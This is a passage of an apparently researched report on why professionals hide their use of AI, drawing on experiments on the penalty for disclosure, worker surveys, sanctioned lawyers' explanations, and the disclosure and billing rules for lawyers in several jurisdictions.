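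In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. A short note above each piece explained the change and ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". The screen also showed the author's rank, either the most junior level or a much more senior one. The rank and the sentence about AI were randomly assigned to each piece of code. The reviewers rated the code, along with the author's competence and laziness.

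The AI sentence made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. Rated competence was 0.034 lower on the study's standardised scale (95% confidence interval -0.130 to +0.061), which the researchers report as d = -0.07. At that size, if one rating made with the AI sentence and one made without it were picked at random, the one without it would be higher about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A penalty as large as the one Gai's team found would have been about -0.28 on the same scale, well outside the interval, but a penalty nearly half that size would just fit inside it. The study therefore rules out a moderate effect more convincingly than a small one.

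Reviewers did rate identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it came from a junior engineer, and they thought its author was less competent. The ratings were therefore sensitive enough to show a bias.

The reviewers were unusually accustomed to AI. Nearly all (97.8%) used it to write code, and more than half did so often or always. On average, they rated their comfort with managers and colleagues knowing this at 6.17 out of 7.

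The main weakness is that the researchers did not check whether reviewers had noticed the sentence about AI. It came at the end of the note without highlighting, while the author's rank stayed visible at the top of the screen, so the effect of rank doesn't show that reviewers read the AI sentence. Some clearly did read it. Among reviewers who left written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the note said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when the note said the author had not. But if only 45% of reviewers noticed the sentence, and they imposed the full penalty that Gai's team found, the average effect across all reviews would be about -0.13, just inside the interval.

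The comparison may also have understated the penalty. At a company where nearly everyone uses AI, reviewers may have doubted the claim that an author had used none, which would have narrowed the gap between the two sets of ratings. Butler and colleagues did not preregister the study, and it covers only one company. Four of the seven researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. The fictional authors had gender-neutral names and pictures, so the results don't show whether women face a larger penalty.

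### Paying to punish AI users

Ratings are free to give, and people may not act on them. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would spend money to punish AI use. They first paid people to count emoji in five pictures, at 20p for each correct answer. Most of the counters could press a button to see the right answer from an AI model. A separate group of 491 people in the UK then received 40p each and learned how many times a counter had used the button. They could keep the money or, with nothing to gain, spend some of it to destroy the counter's £1 bonus, with each 1p spent destroying 5p.

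Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of counters who had no access to AI, so some of the destruction had nothing to do with AI use. They destroyed 36% when the counter had used AI for every picture. Half of the participants destroyed 20% or less, so much of that average comes from a harsh minority.

For some counters, participants saw the number of button presses that the software had recorded, while for others they saw only what the counter had reported.

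| Pictures counted with AI | Bonus destroyed, recorded use | Bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

People who reported little or no AI use lost slightly more than people whose low use was on record. Niszczota and Grützner think that participants suspected the first group of under-reporting. People who reported heavy use lost less than those whose heavy use was on record, perhaps because participants did not doubt them. The differences were small. Among people who did the counting task, those who said they had not used AI lost 1.8 percentage points more than proven non-users, and they did not lose significantly more than people who never had access to it.

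Counting emoji is also an odd kind of work because it has little purpose apart from the effort. Using AI for it comes close to cheating, whereas a client usually wants a good result. The counters also could not leave AI unmentioned, which is how many people hide it in practice. The experiment is therefore more relevant to declarations of non-use, such as those some courts require for witness statements, than to silence. It suggests that people may be a little suspicious of even a truthful declaration.

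People who don't disclose AI use can still be marked down on suspicion of it. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites research by Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott in which evaluators of applications to a charity marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, though nobody had told them to. In the paper's own experiment, participants pasted in text, which the researchers took as a sign of outside help, twice as often when an AI rather than a person would assess them. This is consistent with people expecting human readers to disapprove.

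### How much of the work AI did

In the emoji experiment, punishment increased with each additional use of AI, and studies of writing show a similar pattern. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers discount AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and that an "AI-generated" label does harm mainly when readers take it to mean that a machine did everything.

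Leysen and colleagues tested whether disclosing AI use lowers the ratings that AI reviewers give scientific papers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and replaced only the section in which authors say how they used AI. Six AI models rated each version. None gave significantly lower ratings when the statement disclosed help with writing, code or research than when it said no AI was used. All six gave lower average ratings when it said that AI had done all the work, and three did so when it said that an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the paper. Most levels of AI use were described with only one wording, so the phrasing may partly explain the results. The researchers know of no study that has isolated the effect of such a statement on human reviewers.

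Readers do not always mind knowing that AI was used. Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment in which machine learning experts rated abstracts written by people, generated by AI or edited by AI. Experts who knew how each abstract was produced gave all three kinds higher ratings than experts who had to guess, and they most often preferred the AI-edited version.

This makes it harder to explain why Schilke and Reimann's participants lost trust even when AI had only proofread the text. People may judge a worker's character more strictly than the work, or they may not believe that AI did nothing more than proofread. If they don't believe it, an honest account of minor help loses about as much trust as a vague admission, and a disclosure rule that asks for details will not protect careful users from that loss.

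### Does the penalty fade as AI use becomes normal?

Atlassian, which sells software for office teams, ran the experiment that fits least well with the Microsoft result. In spring 2026, 961 US knowledge workers evaluated the same email summarising a business proposal. An accompanying note either disclosed that the colleague who wrote the email had used AI or described the work without mentioning AI. Atlassian reports that evaluators were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project when the note disclosed AI use. The company's proposed remedy, a workplace culture that celebrates AI, would also help it sell AI features.

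Atlassian's headline figure, that evaluators also found the colleague who admitted using AI "10x lazier", is harder to interpret because a tenfold ratio can come from a low base. If 2% of evaluators thought the colleague who didn't mention AI was lazy and 20% thought so of the one who admitted using it, the ratio would be ten, even though 80% would not have called the second colleague lazy.

When the colleague said they had used AI to support the team and client, 51% of evaluators would recommend them, compared with 43% when the colleague said they had used it to save time. Both figures were well below those for colleagues who did not mention AI.

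The table sets the main experiments side by side, with the results for evaluators who were used to AI in the last column.

| Experiment | Overall penalty | Among evaluators used to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann, 2025 | Trust down 16% to 20% in three examples | Still present |
| Reif and colleagues | Lower ratings for competence and diligence, higher for laziness | Frequent users preferred to hire daily AI users |
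| Gai, Hou and Tu | d = -0.31 for competence | d = -0.02 |
| Butler and colleagues | d = -0.07 for competence, not significant | Nearly all the evaluators used AI |
| Niszczota and Grützner | 36% of the bonus destroyed at full use, against about 10% without access to AI | Punishment rose less steeply with AI use |
| Atlassian | 24 points less likely to recommend | Laziness penalty almost gone in workplaces that celebrate AI |

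Five of the six rows fit the idea that familiarity reduces the penalty. Schilke and Reimann argue in their later paper that disclosure first makes a person's way of working seem unusual, which leads others to question the person's commitment and sincerity, and then to trust them less. If so, people may not raise those doubts once AI use no longer seems unusual. The 94-person experiment is consistent with this sequence but does not prove it, because the researchers measured these impressions without changing them one at a time.

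Most of this evidence is limited because evaluators chose for themselves whether to use AI. People who approve of AI are more likely to take it up, so their tolerance may have come before their use. If so, sceptics who start using AI because an employer insists could still think less of colleagues who admit to using it. Atlassian's finding about workplaces that celebrate AI has the same limitation, because it compares people who already worked in different places.

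Schilke and Reimann's thirteen experiments are the main evidence that the trust penalty for admitting AI use persists. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Butler and colleagues summarise the pooled results as showing that the penalty shrinks but does not disappear among evaluators who favour technology. They read Schilke and Reimann as predicting that the penalty will last, but in an essay published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann themselves say it is unclear whether it will fade.

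Atlassian's results count against the simplest version of the fading argument, that the penalty disappears once enough people use AI. In a companion survey of 1,006 US knowledge workers, 94% had used AI at work in the previous month, close to the 97.8% at Microsoft. Yet Atlassian found a large penalty, while Butler and colleagues found none at Microsoft. The task may explain the difference, since engineers expect AI in code more than colleagues expect it in an email. The comparison could also explain it, because Atlassian compared disclosure with silence and the Microsoft study compared it with a statement that the author had not used AI. Or the Microsoft reviewers may have overlooked the disclosure.

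The penalty for admitting AI use seems to weaken where evaluators use AI for the same kind of work and their employer openly approves of it. High adoption across the economy does not seem to be enough. To be more certain, researchers would need to repeat one experiment in the same organisation as AI use spreads, or give AI tools to a random half of the evaluators and see whether they judge AI use less harshly.

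## What other reasons do professionals have for hiding it?

Fear of being judged only partly explains why professionals hide their AI use. Ivanti asked office workers who hid theirs from their employer why. EMARKETER lists their answers, which add up to more than 100% because people could give several.

| Reason for secrecy | Share |
|---|---|
| They like having a "secret advantage" | 36% |
| Higher productivity could bring them more work | 30% |
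| Their job could be cut or reduced | 30% |
| Their skills could seem less valuable | 29% |
| People might question their abilities | 27% |
| The public has a poor opinion of AI tools | 24% |
| They want to avoid the IT department's approval process | 21% |

Judging by the survey's other figures, these percentages are based on roughly 800 people. Many older workers in the Slingshot survey covered by BetaNews gave a more innocent reason, that they saw no need to mention AI. Ivanti's list leaves this out, probably because Ivanti asked only about people who were keeping a secret.

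Whether not mentioning AI use is dishonest depends mostly on what the person believes the other party would want to know. Someone who keeps quiet because a client would object is deceiving the client, but someone who thinks the client wouldn't care is not, even if that turns out to be wrong.

### No rule, or nothing worth mentioning

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, tested how much writers and readers disagree about when AI use is worth mentioning. Each of 727 people in the US read a short scenario in which AI had helped with a text, such as a cover letter, a software tutorial or a travel blog, and no rule forbade using AI. Some imagined having written the text, and others imagined reading it. They then answered yes or no to whether the writer needed to disclose the AI use.

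In scenarios where the writer had no clear plan and let AI take the lead, writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of thinking disclosure necessary. If half of readers wanted disclosure, about 17% of writers would agree. Writers and readers roughly agreed about scenarios where the writer had a plan and steered AI towards it, because the statistical model's adjustment for those scenarios (+1.547 on the log-odds scale) almost cancels the original difference (-1.593). The disagreement was therefore concentrated in the cases where AI had led, which are the ones readers most wanted to know about.

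Participants who thought disclosure unnecessary said, for example, that "There is no specific rule requiring disclosure", that AI's role "was pretty minor" or that "It is a common practice". One compared AI to a friend to bounce ideas off. They were responding to imagined situations, few of which resembled paid professional work, but their reasons match those of the freelancers who told Hwang and colleagues that AI was like a spell-checker.

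Professionals often have a fair reason to say nothing when no rule requires disclosure. In *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (Michigan Public, 2026), Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, said she saw no consensus on AI ethics among lawyers "beyond, 'You have to make sure it's correct.'" A lawyer who checks every citation, and whose judge and client have never asked about AI, can honestly conclude that nobody expects a disclosure. Office workers often have even less guidance. In a WalkMe survey reported by Fortune (2026), 34% of workers didn't know which AI tools their employer had approved. Only 21% had ever been warned about AI policy, although 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for using unapproved tools.

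Some professionals also prefer not to find out whether they may use AI. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) surveyed 1,250 people at large companies, and 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that they couldn't. The share was higher among senior leaders (46%). These people may not know the rule, but they suspect what it is and avoid finding out. That is close to the deliberate avoidance that can count as bad faith in cases like *Mata v. Avianca*.

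A vague rule also doesn't excuse hiding AI use from someone who asks about it. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "passive non-disclosure", in which people admit using AI only when asked, from "active concealment", in which they hide it even then. Fortune reported that in Slack's 2024 research, 26% of workers who were quiet about their AI use would share it only if asked. Their silence is passive, though some may know that their manager would want to be told.

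Other people keep quiet because they expect a disclosure to mislead. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own work and one that did not. People who were proud of the work were not always willing to disclose AI's part in it. One person worried that others would think the code "was mostly or entirely AI generated" and discount the human contribution. Several were happy to explain what AI had done but disliked a bare label. The study is exploratory, as only 52 people finished the survey and the researchers recruited them largely through their own networks, which were full of heavy AI users.

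Fear of losing credit is understandable, but it doesn't make it honest to hide AI use. Readers who aren't told may give the writer too much credit. Some of Wei et al.'s respondents would tell coworkers about their AI use but not clients, which suggests they knew the clients might mind.

### Bans and confidential data

Someone who uses AI despite a ban can't disclose it without admitting they broke the rule. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. The share was far higher in PagerDuty's survey, where 66% of AI users had used tools they believed were not allowed. PagerDuty surveyed only large companies and left out people who had never used AI at work, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

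Breaking an employer's AI rules can have serious consequences. Gloucestershire Police in England dismissed a member of staff who had used AI against the force's rules and used personal accounts to get around website blocks. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of those who had broken what they believed were the rules said they had faced a warning, disciplinary action or another formal consequence. Some may have felt entitled to ignore a ban, since 81% of all respondents thought leaders were subject to different rules or treatment. That is a reason to object to the rule, but it doesn't justify hiding a breach from a client or manager.

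Professionals who are allowed to use AI may still hide it if they gave it information they had promised to protect. A lawyer who admits summarising a client's documents with a personal chatbot account also admits sending those documents to an outside company. In PagerDuty's survey, 34% of office professionals had entered customer information into public AI tools, and 31% had entered confidential company documents or strategies. James Longster, a technology lawyer quoted by Claims Journal, said that consumer versions of AI tools will take in such data and use it for training.

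It is plausible that some people hide AI use because they have leaked something, but this is an inference, since no survey here included that question. Hiding AI use for this reason does more harm than hiding it for most others, because a client who doesn't know about a leak can't ask the AI company to delete the data or warn the people it concerns.

### Keeping the gains

If a worker reveals that AI has cut a three-hour task to 20 minutes, the employer may respond with praise, more tasks or a smaller team. Hvylya reports that Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, wrote in The Economist that some people "quietly work 90% less" and see no reason to say so. Workers have reason to expect the employer to take back the time they save. emexmag describes a survey in which only 21% of employees said AI had let them work fewer hours, and many found that new tasks filled the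 time they had saved. EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily* covers a survey by the payroll company Gusto, in which 24% of US employees thought their company profited from staff using AI while they saw no financial benefit themselves.

Fear of replacement is widespread too. In the Deloitte survey of 25,000 people, 63% worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. That figure doesn't measure how many hid their use of AI, but Ivanti's respondents linked this fear to hiding it.

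For these reasons, people sometimes hide how they use AI rather than the fact that they use it. OODA Loop's *Why Employees Aren’t Transparent About Their AI Usage* excerpts a Harvard Business Review article about a physician who had written an unusually good prompt template for an AI tool that his organisation had approved. His colleagues were struggling with the same tool, and he believed the template would help them, but he hadn't shared it. This isn't hidden use in the sense of this report, since nothing suggests that he concealed his use of the tool.

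The case of an employee who keeps the time saved is less clear. If the job is to produce a report by Friday and the employee finishes it on Tuesday with AI, the employer still gets everything the contract promised. But if the contract pays for hours worked, claiming to have worked on Wednesday and Thursday would be a lie.

Hourly billing gives lawyers and consultants a stronger form of the same incentive. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour, and a brief that used to take ten hours now takes four with a chatbot. An honest bill falls from $3,000 to $1,200. A bill for ten hours would be false whether or not the client knew about the chatbot, and professional rules on fees restrict what lawyers can charge for the time they save. A lawyer who charges a fixed price can stay silent about the chatbot without writing a false bill, but a client who learns about it may ask for a discount.

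There is little direct evidence of how often professionals hide AI use to protect their fees, because few would admit it. A judge in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a case about unpaid legal fees for similar AI errors. 404 Media reported that a lawyer who follows such cases joked afterward that two clients "basically were paying for ChatGPT" to argue against itself. A client might object to such a bill, but the joke isn't evidence that the lawyers kept quiet to protect their fees.

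### What sanctioned lawyers told the courts

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025, draws on dozens of court records in which lawyers formally explained or apologised for AI errors. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. The news site Ars Technica reviewed 23 sanctions cases and similarly found that the most common excuse was not knowing that AI had been used, according to an excerpt in Briefly's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*.

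Some of the lawyers said that a person working for them had used it:

- A Texas lawyer who still uses a dictation phone said that his law clerk had drafted a response with AI without his knowledge. He then banned his staff from using it, and gave the court a $480 computer repair bill as evidence of his office's technical problems.
- A Florida lawyer working for free on an appeal, a field he didn't know, said he had paid a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief and had filed it without checking the authorities.
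- A partner at the firm Hagens Berman did not know that a contract attorney had used AI to draft briefs, the firm told a court, according to Law360's *Hagens Berman Seeks To Limit Sanctions For AI Mistakes* (2025).

If these accounts are true, the lawyers who signed the documents did not hide AI use from the court. Their assistants may have hidden it from them, for the same reasons other employees do. A rule that requires the signing lawyer to disclose AI use will miss such cases unless the lawyer asks everyone who worked on the document.

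Others said they hadn't recognised the tool as AI. A California lawyer claimed to have mistaken Google's AI summaries for ordinary search results. A Louisiana lawyer said she had checked her citations with a Westlaw research product without realising that it included AI.

Many of the remaining explanations were about time and distraction. An Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline, and a New York lawyer blamed the recent death of her husband. Lawyers in Michigan said their internet connection had failed as a midnight deadline approached, when they had about 1,500 pages of exhibits to file. According to a filing reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, lawyers short of time used AI for an outline and confirmed that the cases were real, but didn't compare the quotations with the opinions word for word.

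These reasons explain why nobody caught the errors, but not why nobody mentioned AI. The lawyers also gave them to judges who were deciding whether to punish them. Where a sanction depends on bad faith, a lawyer has a strong incentive to say "I didn't know," true or not. Outside court, a Hawaii lawyer who was sanctioned $100 over a brief drafted by a hired attorney came closest to explaining the silence. The lawyer told 404 Media by phone that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is only a problem if they get caught.

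### When hiding pays: an illustrative example

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates that remark. Suppose a lawyer who discloses AI use loses 3 units of money, reputation or both, for example because a judge reads the brief more sceptically. A lawyer who hides it has a 2% chance of being found out and losing 50 units. The average loss from hiding it is then 50 × 0.02 = 1 unit, which is less than 3, so a lawyer who cares only about these losses will hide it.

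| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Cost if discovered | Chance of discovery | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 50 | 2% | 1 | Hide |
| Discovery becomes likelier | 3 | 50 | 10% | 5 | Disclose |
| The court promises not to hold disclosure against anyone | 0.5 | 50 | 2% | 1 | Disclose |
| Discovery is likelier, but confessing when caught halves the cost | 3 | 25 | 10% | 2.5 | Hide |
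| AI is banned, so disclosure brings the full penalty | 50 | 50 | 10% | 5 | Hide |

The break-even chance of discovery is the harm from disclosing divided by the harm from being discovered, which is 6% at the starting point (3 ÷ 50). A court can promise no adverse inference, meaning that it won't think worse of a document for disclosing AI use, and Canada's Federal Court has done so. If such a promise cuts the harm from disclosing to 0.5, the break-even chance falls to 1%, which favors disclosure without any improvement in detection. But the promise covers only the court's own reaction, and the client and the opposing lawyers may still react badly.

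The fourth row shows a drawback of leniency. The Ars Technica review, excerpted in beSpacific's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reports that judges often said the simplest way to reduce a sanction was to admit AI use as soon as it was detected. This discourages people from lying once they are caught, as Schwartz and LoDuca did in *Mata*, but it also reduces the penalty they risk by saying nothing at the start. Under a ban, someone who has already used AI gains nothing by disclosing it unless discovery is certain. A ban can still work by deterring people from using AI in the first place, but the table doesn't include the option of not using it.

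The calculation also doesn't include what people gain by hiding AI use. If silence protects 4 units of fees or free time, disclosure effectively means losing 7, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 14% before disclosure left the professional better off. It also leaves out the harm to clients and the possibility that people misjudge their chances of being caught.

Conscience can lead people either to disclose AI use or to hide it. Atlassian found that nearly 80% of US knowledge workers said they were entirely open with managers and peers about using AI, even though its experiment showed that silence was safer. They may have overstated their openness or underestimated the penalty for disclosure, but some people presumably disclose because they think they should. Others hide AI use because they feel guilty about it. Zhang and colleagues classified 77 cases in which people wanted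 to hide their use of a chatbot, and the most common reason, in 26 cases, was the person's own moral doubt. One person felt like a fraud after using ChatGPT to help draft a recommendation letter for an immigration application. Many of the cases came from private life, so the proportion may differ at work.

Finally, the example assumes that people make a decision each time. Someone who has drafted emails with a chatbot every day for two years probably doesn't think about the chance of discovery before sending the next one. Raising that chance won't change their behaviour unless something, such as a question on a filing form, makes them think about it.

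## What must lawyers tell their clients about AI?

Lawyers in the United States do not have to tell clients every time they use AI. They generally need a client's consent before putting the client's information into a tool that might expose it, and they must answer truthfully if the client asks. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, issued the most influential statement of these duties, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024.

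The ABA writes model rules of conduct, which states adopt with their own changes, and opinions on what those rules mean. These opinions are persuasive but not binding, as the law firm Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes, and the ABA does not license or discipline lawyers. What a lawyer must do therefore depends on the state.

### What Formal Opinion 512 requires

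The opinion applies existing duties to AI. Competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and cannot do, and to check its output. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not read every contract in a large set. A client may therefore pay for summaries that no person has fully checked, and the duty of competence does not by itself require the lawyer to tell the client.

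The firmest rule about clients comes from the duty of confidentiality. The opinion requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a "self-learning" tool, which absorbs what users type and may reproduce it in later answers. This applies even to a tool that only one firm uses, because a colleague on another case could receive the information in an answer and pass it on without realising where it came from.

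To get informed consent, the lawyer has to explain why the AI tool would help, what kinds of information it would receive, how that information might get out, and how others could use it against the client. A general sentence in the engagement letter (the contract between lawyer and client) is not enough.

The duty of communication covers most other situations in which lawyers must tell clients about AI. It requires lawyers to consult clients reasonably about how they will pursue the clients' goals.

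| Situation | What the opinion requires |
|---|---|
| The lawyer wants to put case information into a self-learning tool | Informed consent beforehand |
| The client asks whether the lawyer used AI, or how the lawyer did the work | A truthful answer |
| The engagement letter or the client's written guidelines call for disclosure | Disclosure |
| AI output will influence a significant decision, such as a forecast of how a lawsuit will end | Consultation with the client |
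| AI use affects the basis or the reasonableness of the fee | Consultation with the client |
| The client hired the lawyer for personal skill and judgement, and would reasonably expect the lawyer not to use AI for the work | Disclosure |
| The lawyer asks a chatbot for general ideas and enters nothing about the case | No consent; usually no disclosure |

Outside these situations, a lawyer may normally stay silent. The opinion states that, depending on the circumstances, "client disclosure may be unnecessary". For example, a lawyer probably doesn't need to tell a client that a chatbot shortened a routine letter containing no client information. Silence is much harder to justify when the lawyer hides that a chatbot wrote a memo because they expect the client to object, since that expectation is good evidence that the client would reasonably want to know.

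The opinion is less clear about tools that do not learn from their users, such as a product whose seller promises by contract not to train on customers' data. Its discussion of confidentiality requires consent only for self-learning tools, but its discussion of communication repeats the requirement without that limit. The narrower reading fits the opinion's reasoning better, because the danger it describes is that a tool could reveal a client's information in later answers.

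Firms can tell clients only about AI use they know of, so supervision matters. Some sanctioned lawyers claimed that a clerk or contractor had used AI without telling them. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, train their staff, and look into the security of outside suppliers.

### A ten-hour task that now takes two

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour for a contract review that used to take ten hours and cost $3,000. With AI, the review takes two hours, including writing the instructions and checking the result.

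Under the opinion, an hourly lawyer may charge for those two hours, which is $600. The lawyer may not bill for the eight hours saved. Lawyers also may not charge for learning to use a tool that they will also use for other clients, unless this client asked for that tool. A general subscription counts as overhead, like office rent. If the supplier charges $40 for use on this one case and the client agreed beforehand to cover it, the lawyer can add the $40 without a markup, for a total of $640.

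The lawyer would have to charge $1,500 an hour to earn the old $3,000 honestly in two hours. The client would have to agree to that rate in advance, and the rate would have to be reasonable.

Flat fees are harder to judge. If the client agreed to pay $3,000 for the review however long it took, the invoice contains no false hours, but the opinion warns that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable when AI makes the work much faster. It gives no formula for a reduction, so it doesn't settle whether a $1,500 fee would be low enough. That fee would halve the client's cost and still pay the lawyer $750 for each hour worked.

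Virginia has rejected this approach. In November 2025 its highest court approved *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (Supreme Court of Virginia, 2025), which holds that charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is "not per se unreasonable". Time is only one factor in a reasonable fee. Others include the result, the lawyer's experience and the skill required, which may rise if the lawyer has to recognise a chatbot's mistakes. The opinion says that "contrary views" fail to appreciate the value of new technology. The Daily Record (2025), a Maryland newspaper, pointed out the conflict with the ABA after the Virginia State Bar adopted its version, and added that Maryland's own ethics committees had not yet addressed billing for AI. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* also says that the ABA's opinion "misfires" on fees.

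| Charge for the two-hour review | ABA opinion | Virginia opinion |
|---|---|---|
| $600, billed as two hours | Allowed | Allowed |
| $3,000, billed as ten hours | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| $3,000 flat fee | May be unreasonable | Not unreasonable merely because AI saved time, but the lawyer must explain the fee adequately |

Virginia has the better argument about flat fees in general. A lawyer who agrees to a fixed price bears the loss if the job takes 20 hours, so it seems fair to let them keep some of the gain if it takes two. But the Virginia opinion also predicts that competition will bring prices down over time, and clients can hardly bargain over savings they don't know about. The opinion requires more explanation when a tool has greatly reduced the lawyer's time, but it doesn't say that the explanation must mention AI, so a lawyer could perhaps satisfy it by talking about expertise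 and "efficiencies".

The ABA's requirement to consult the client when AI affects the fee matters most for flat fees. A lawyer who bills by the hour and hides AI use can overcharge only by misstating the hours, but a flat-fee lawyer can overcharge with an accurate bill. For example, a client might agree to pay $3,000 because they believe the job still takes ten hours, without being told that AI has shortened it.

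### Changes in the states since 2024

California has gone further than the ABA in requiring lawyers to consider disclosure. The State Bar of California's first guidance on generative AI, published in November 2023, said that lawyers "should consider" telling clients about their use of it. In May 2026 its board approved a replacement, set out in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026). Under the replacement, a lawyer "must consider disclosure", including how the lawyer will use the technology and its benefits and risks. A lawyer who carefully considers disclosure and decides against it has still complied. Much like the ABA, the guidance suggests disclosure where AI "materially affects decision-making processes".

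In California, whether a lawyer needs a client's consent to use an AI tool depends on the tool's risks, not on whether it is self-learning. Lawyers must not enter confidential information into any AI product that may pose material risks to confidentiality or security unless the client gives informed consent. That can include a product that never trains on users' data but stores it carelessly. The 2026 text also covers agentic AI, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks with little human involvement. An agent with standing access to a firm's email and files could expose one client's secrets while working for another, so lawyers have to limit its access and review what it sends out.

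Fee agreements in California should state how much generative AI affects the lawyer's rates, whatever the billing method. Mohebbi and Brewer's version lets lawyers build time savings into competitive flat fees, but forbids any markup on AI costs without the client's informed written consent. For the contract review, a California client should therefore learn that AI affects the price before agreeing to it. Virginia does not clearly guarantee this.

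The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add to the official comments on the state's conduct rules. One proposed comment would require lawyers to assess throughout a case what they need to tell the client about technology. Another would define "reveal" to include exposing confidential information to an AI tool where this creates a substantial risk of misuse. A lawyer could then breach confidentiality by pasting a document into an AI tool, even if no other person read it. The State Bar is taking public comments on the proposals until January 12, 2027.

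Florida's Ethics Opinion 24-1, as quoted by Katten, recommends that lawyers get a client's informed consent before using an outside company's AI program if this would disclose "any confidential information". Other states have stayed closer to the existing rules. Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 covers generative and agentic AI but creates no new duties, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

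### England and Wales, and Ontario

In England and Wales, the answer depends on the kind of lawyer. Barristers, who mainly argue cases in court and give specialist advice, have the more explicit duty. Their regulator, the Bar Standards Board (2026), introduced guidance on 18 May 2026 that says they "must be transparent" about their use of AI tools, especially if a client asks or if the AI use materially affects the service. The word "especially" leaves it unclear whether a barrister must volunteer minor uses. The Board probably did not want every use disclosed, since it singled out the important ones.

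Solicitors, who advise most clients directly, answer to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). Slides from a 2025 conference, *Innovating with AI in your firm* (SRA, 2025), described transparency with clients as "essential". But the regulator's warning notice of August 2026, *Misuse of AI* (SRA, 2026), contains no express duty to tell clients about AI. It relies on broader rules, including one against misleading clients "by your own acts or omissions". A solicitor could break that rule by saying nothing to a client who they know cares about AI use and wrongly believes none is involved. The solicitors' code also requires them to put clients in a position to make informed decisions about how their matter will be handled. That provision seems relevant, though the notice does not list it.

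The notice is much firmer about confidentiality. It says solicitors should enter client information into an AI tool only where contractual and technical safeguards protect it, and should not let a supplier train on it without explicit authorisation. It cites a 2026 immigration case in which a tribunal said that putting client letters into a tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". That is an overstatement, since chatbot conversations are not normally published. The SRA describes the risk more carefully, but still warns that a client could permanently lose legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of evidence.

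Ontario leaves more to the lawyer. The Law Society of Ontario's *White Paper on Licensee Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks lawyers and paralegals to consider whether to tell clients, and offers four questions:

- Will the AI use become public anyway, for example because a court requires disclosure?
- Does the client reasonably expect a lawyer or paralegal to prepare the material?
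- Could AI use harm the client's reputation or create some other risk?
- Does the tool need the client's personal or proprietary information?

For hourly work, lawyers may charge only for time they actually spend. Clio, which sells software to law firms, says in *Law Society AI Guidance* that as of April 2026, using AI did not by itself require Ontario lawyers to tell their clients about it. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic, complains in *Addressing AI use in the Legal Profession* that Ontario's conduct rules give lawyers no clear guidance on how to use AI.

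### What clients ask for and what they learn

Large companies can write their own disclosure rules. Many give the law firms they hire outside-counsel guidelines, which are written terms on matters such as staffing and billing. These can require, restrict or forbid the use of AI. Under both the ABA opinion and California's guidance, lawyers have a professional duty to follow such terms. Someone hiring a lawyer for a divorce is unlikely to have such guidelines and has to think to ask about AI.

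Companies rarely publish these guidelines, so it is hard to say how many mention AI or whether firms obey them. Legal Aid Ontario, a public body, has published its requirement. From January 2026, its *2026 update to Lawyer Self-Report* (2025) requires the private lawyers on its roster to confirm each year that they have read and are following the Law Society's AI guidance, including the white paper. Legal Aid Ontario, which pays these lawyers, therefore learns something about their practices, but their clients do not. Since the white paper's guidance is only to consider disclosure, a lawyer could truthfully confirm compliance without ever having told a client about AI.

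There is little direct evidence of how often lawyers tell clients that they use AI. The SRA has seen confidential client information go into public AI tools, but in its notice it did not report how often this happened or whether the clients knew. The nearest comparison is Hwang and colleagues' finding that clients expected unprompted disclosure more often than freelancers said they would give it. The gap may be smaller in law, because lawyers owe their clients stricter duties than most freelancers do. But a gap could easily remain if the duty to disclose depends on each lawyer's judgement.

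### Do clients buy results or methods?

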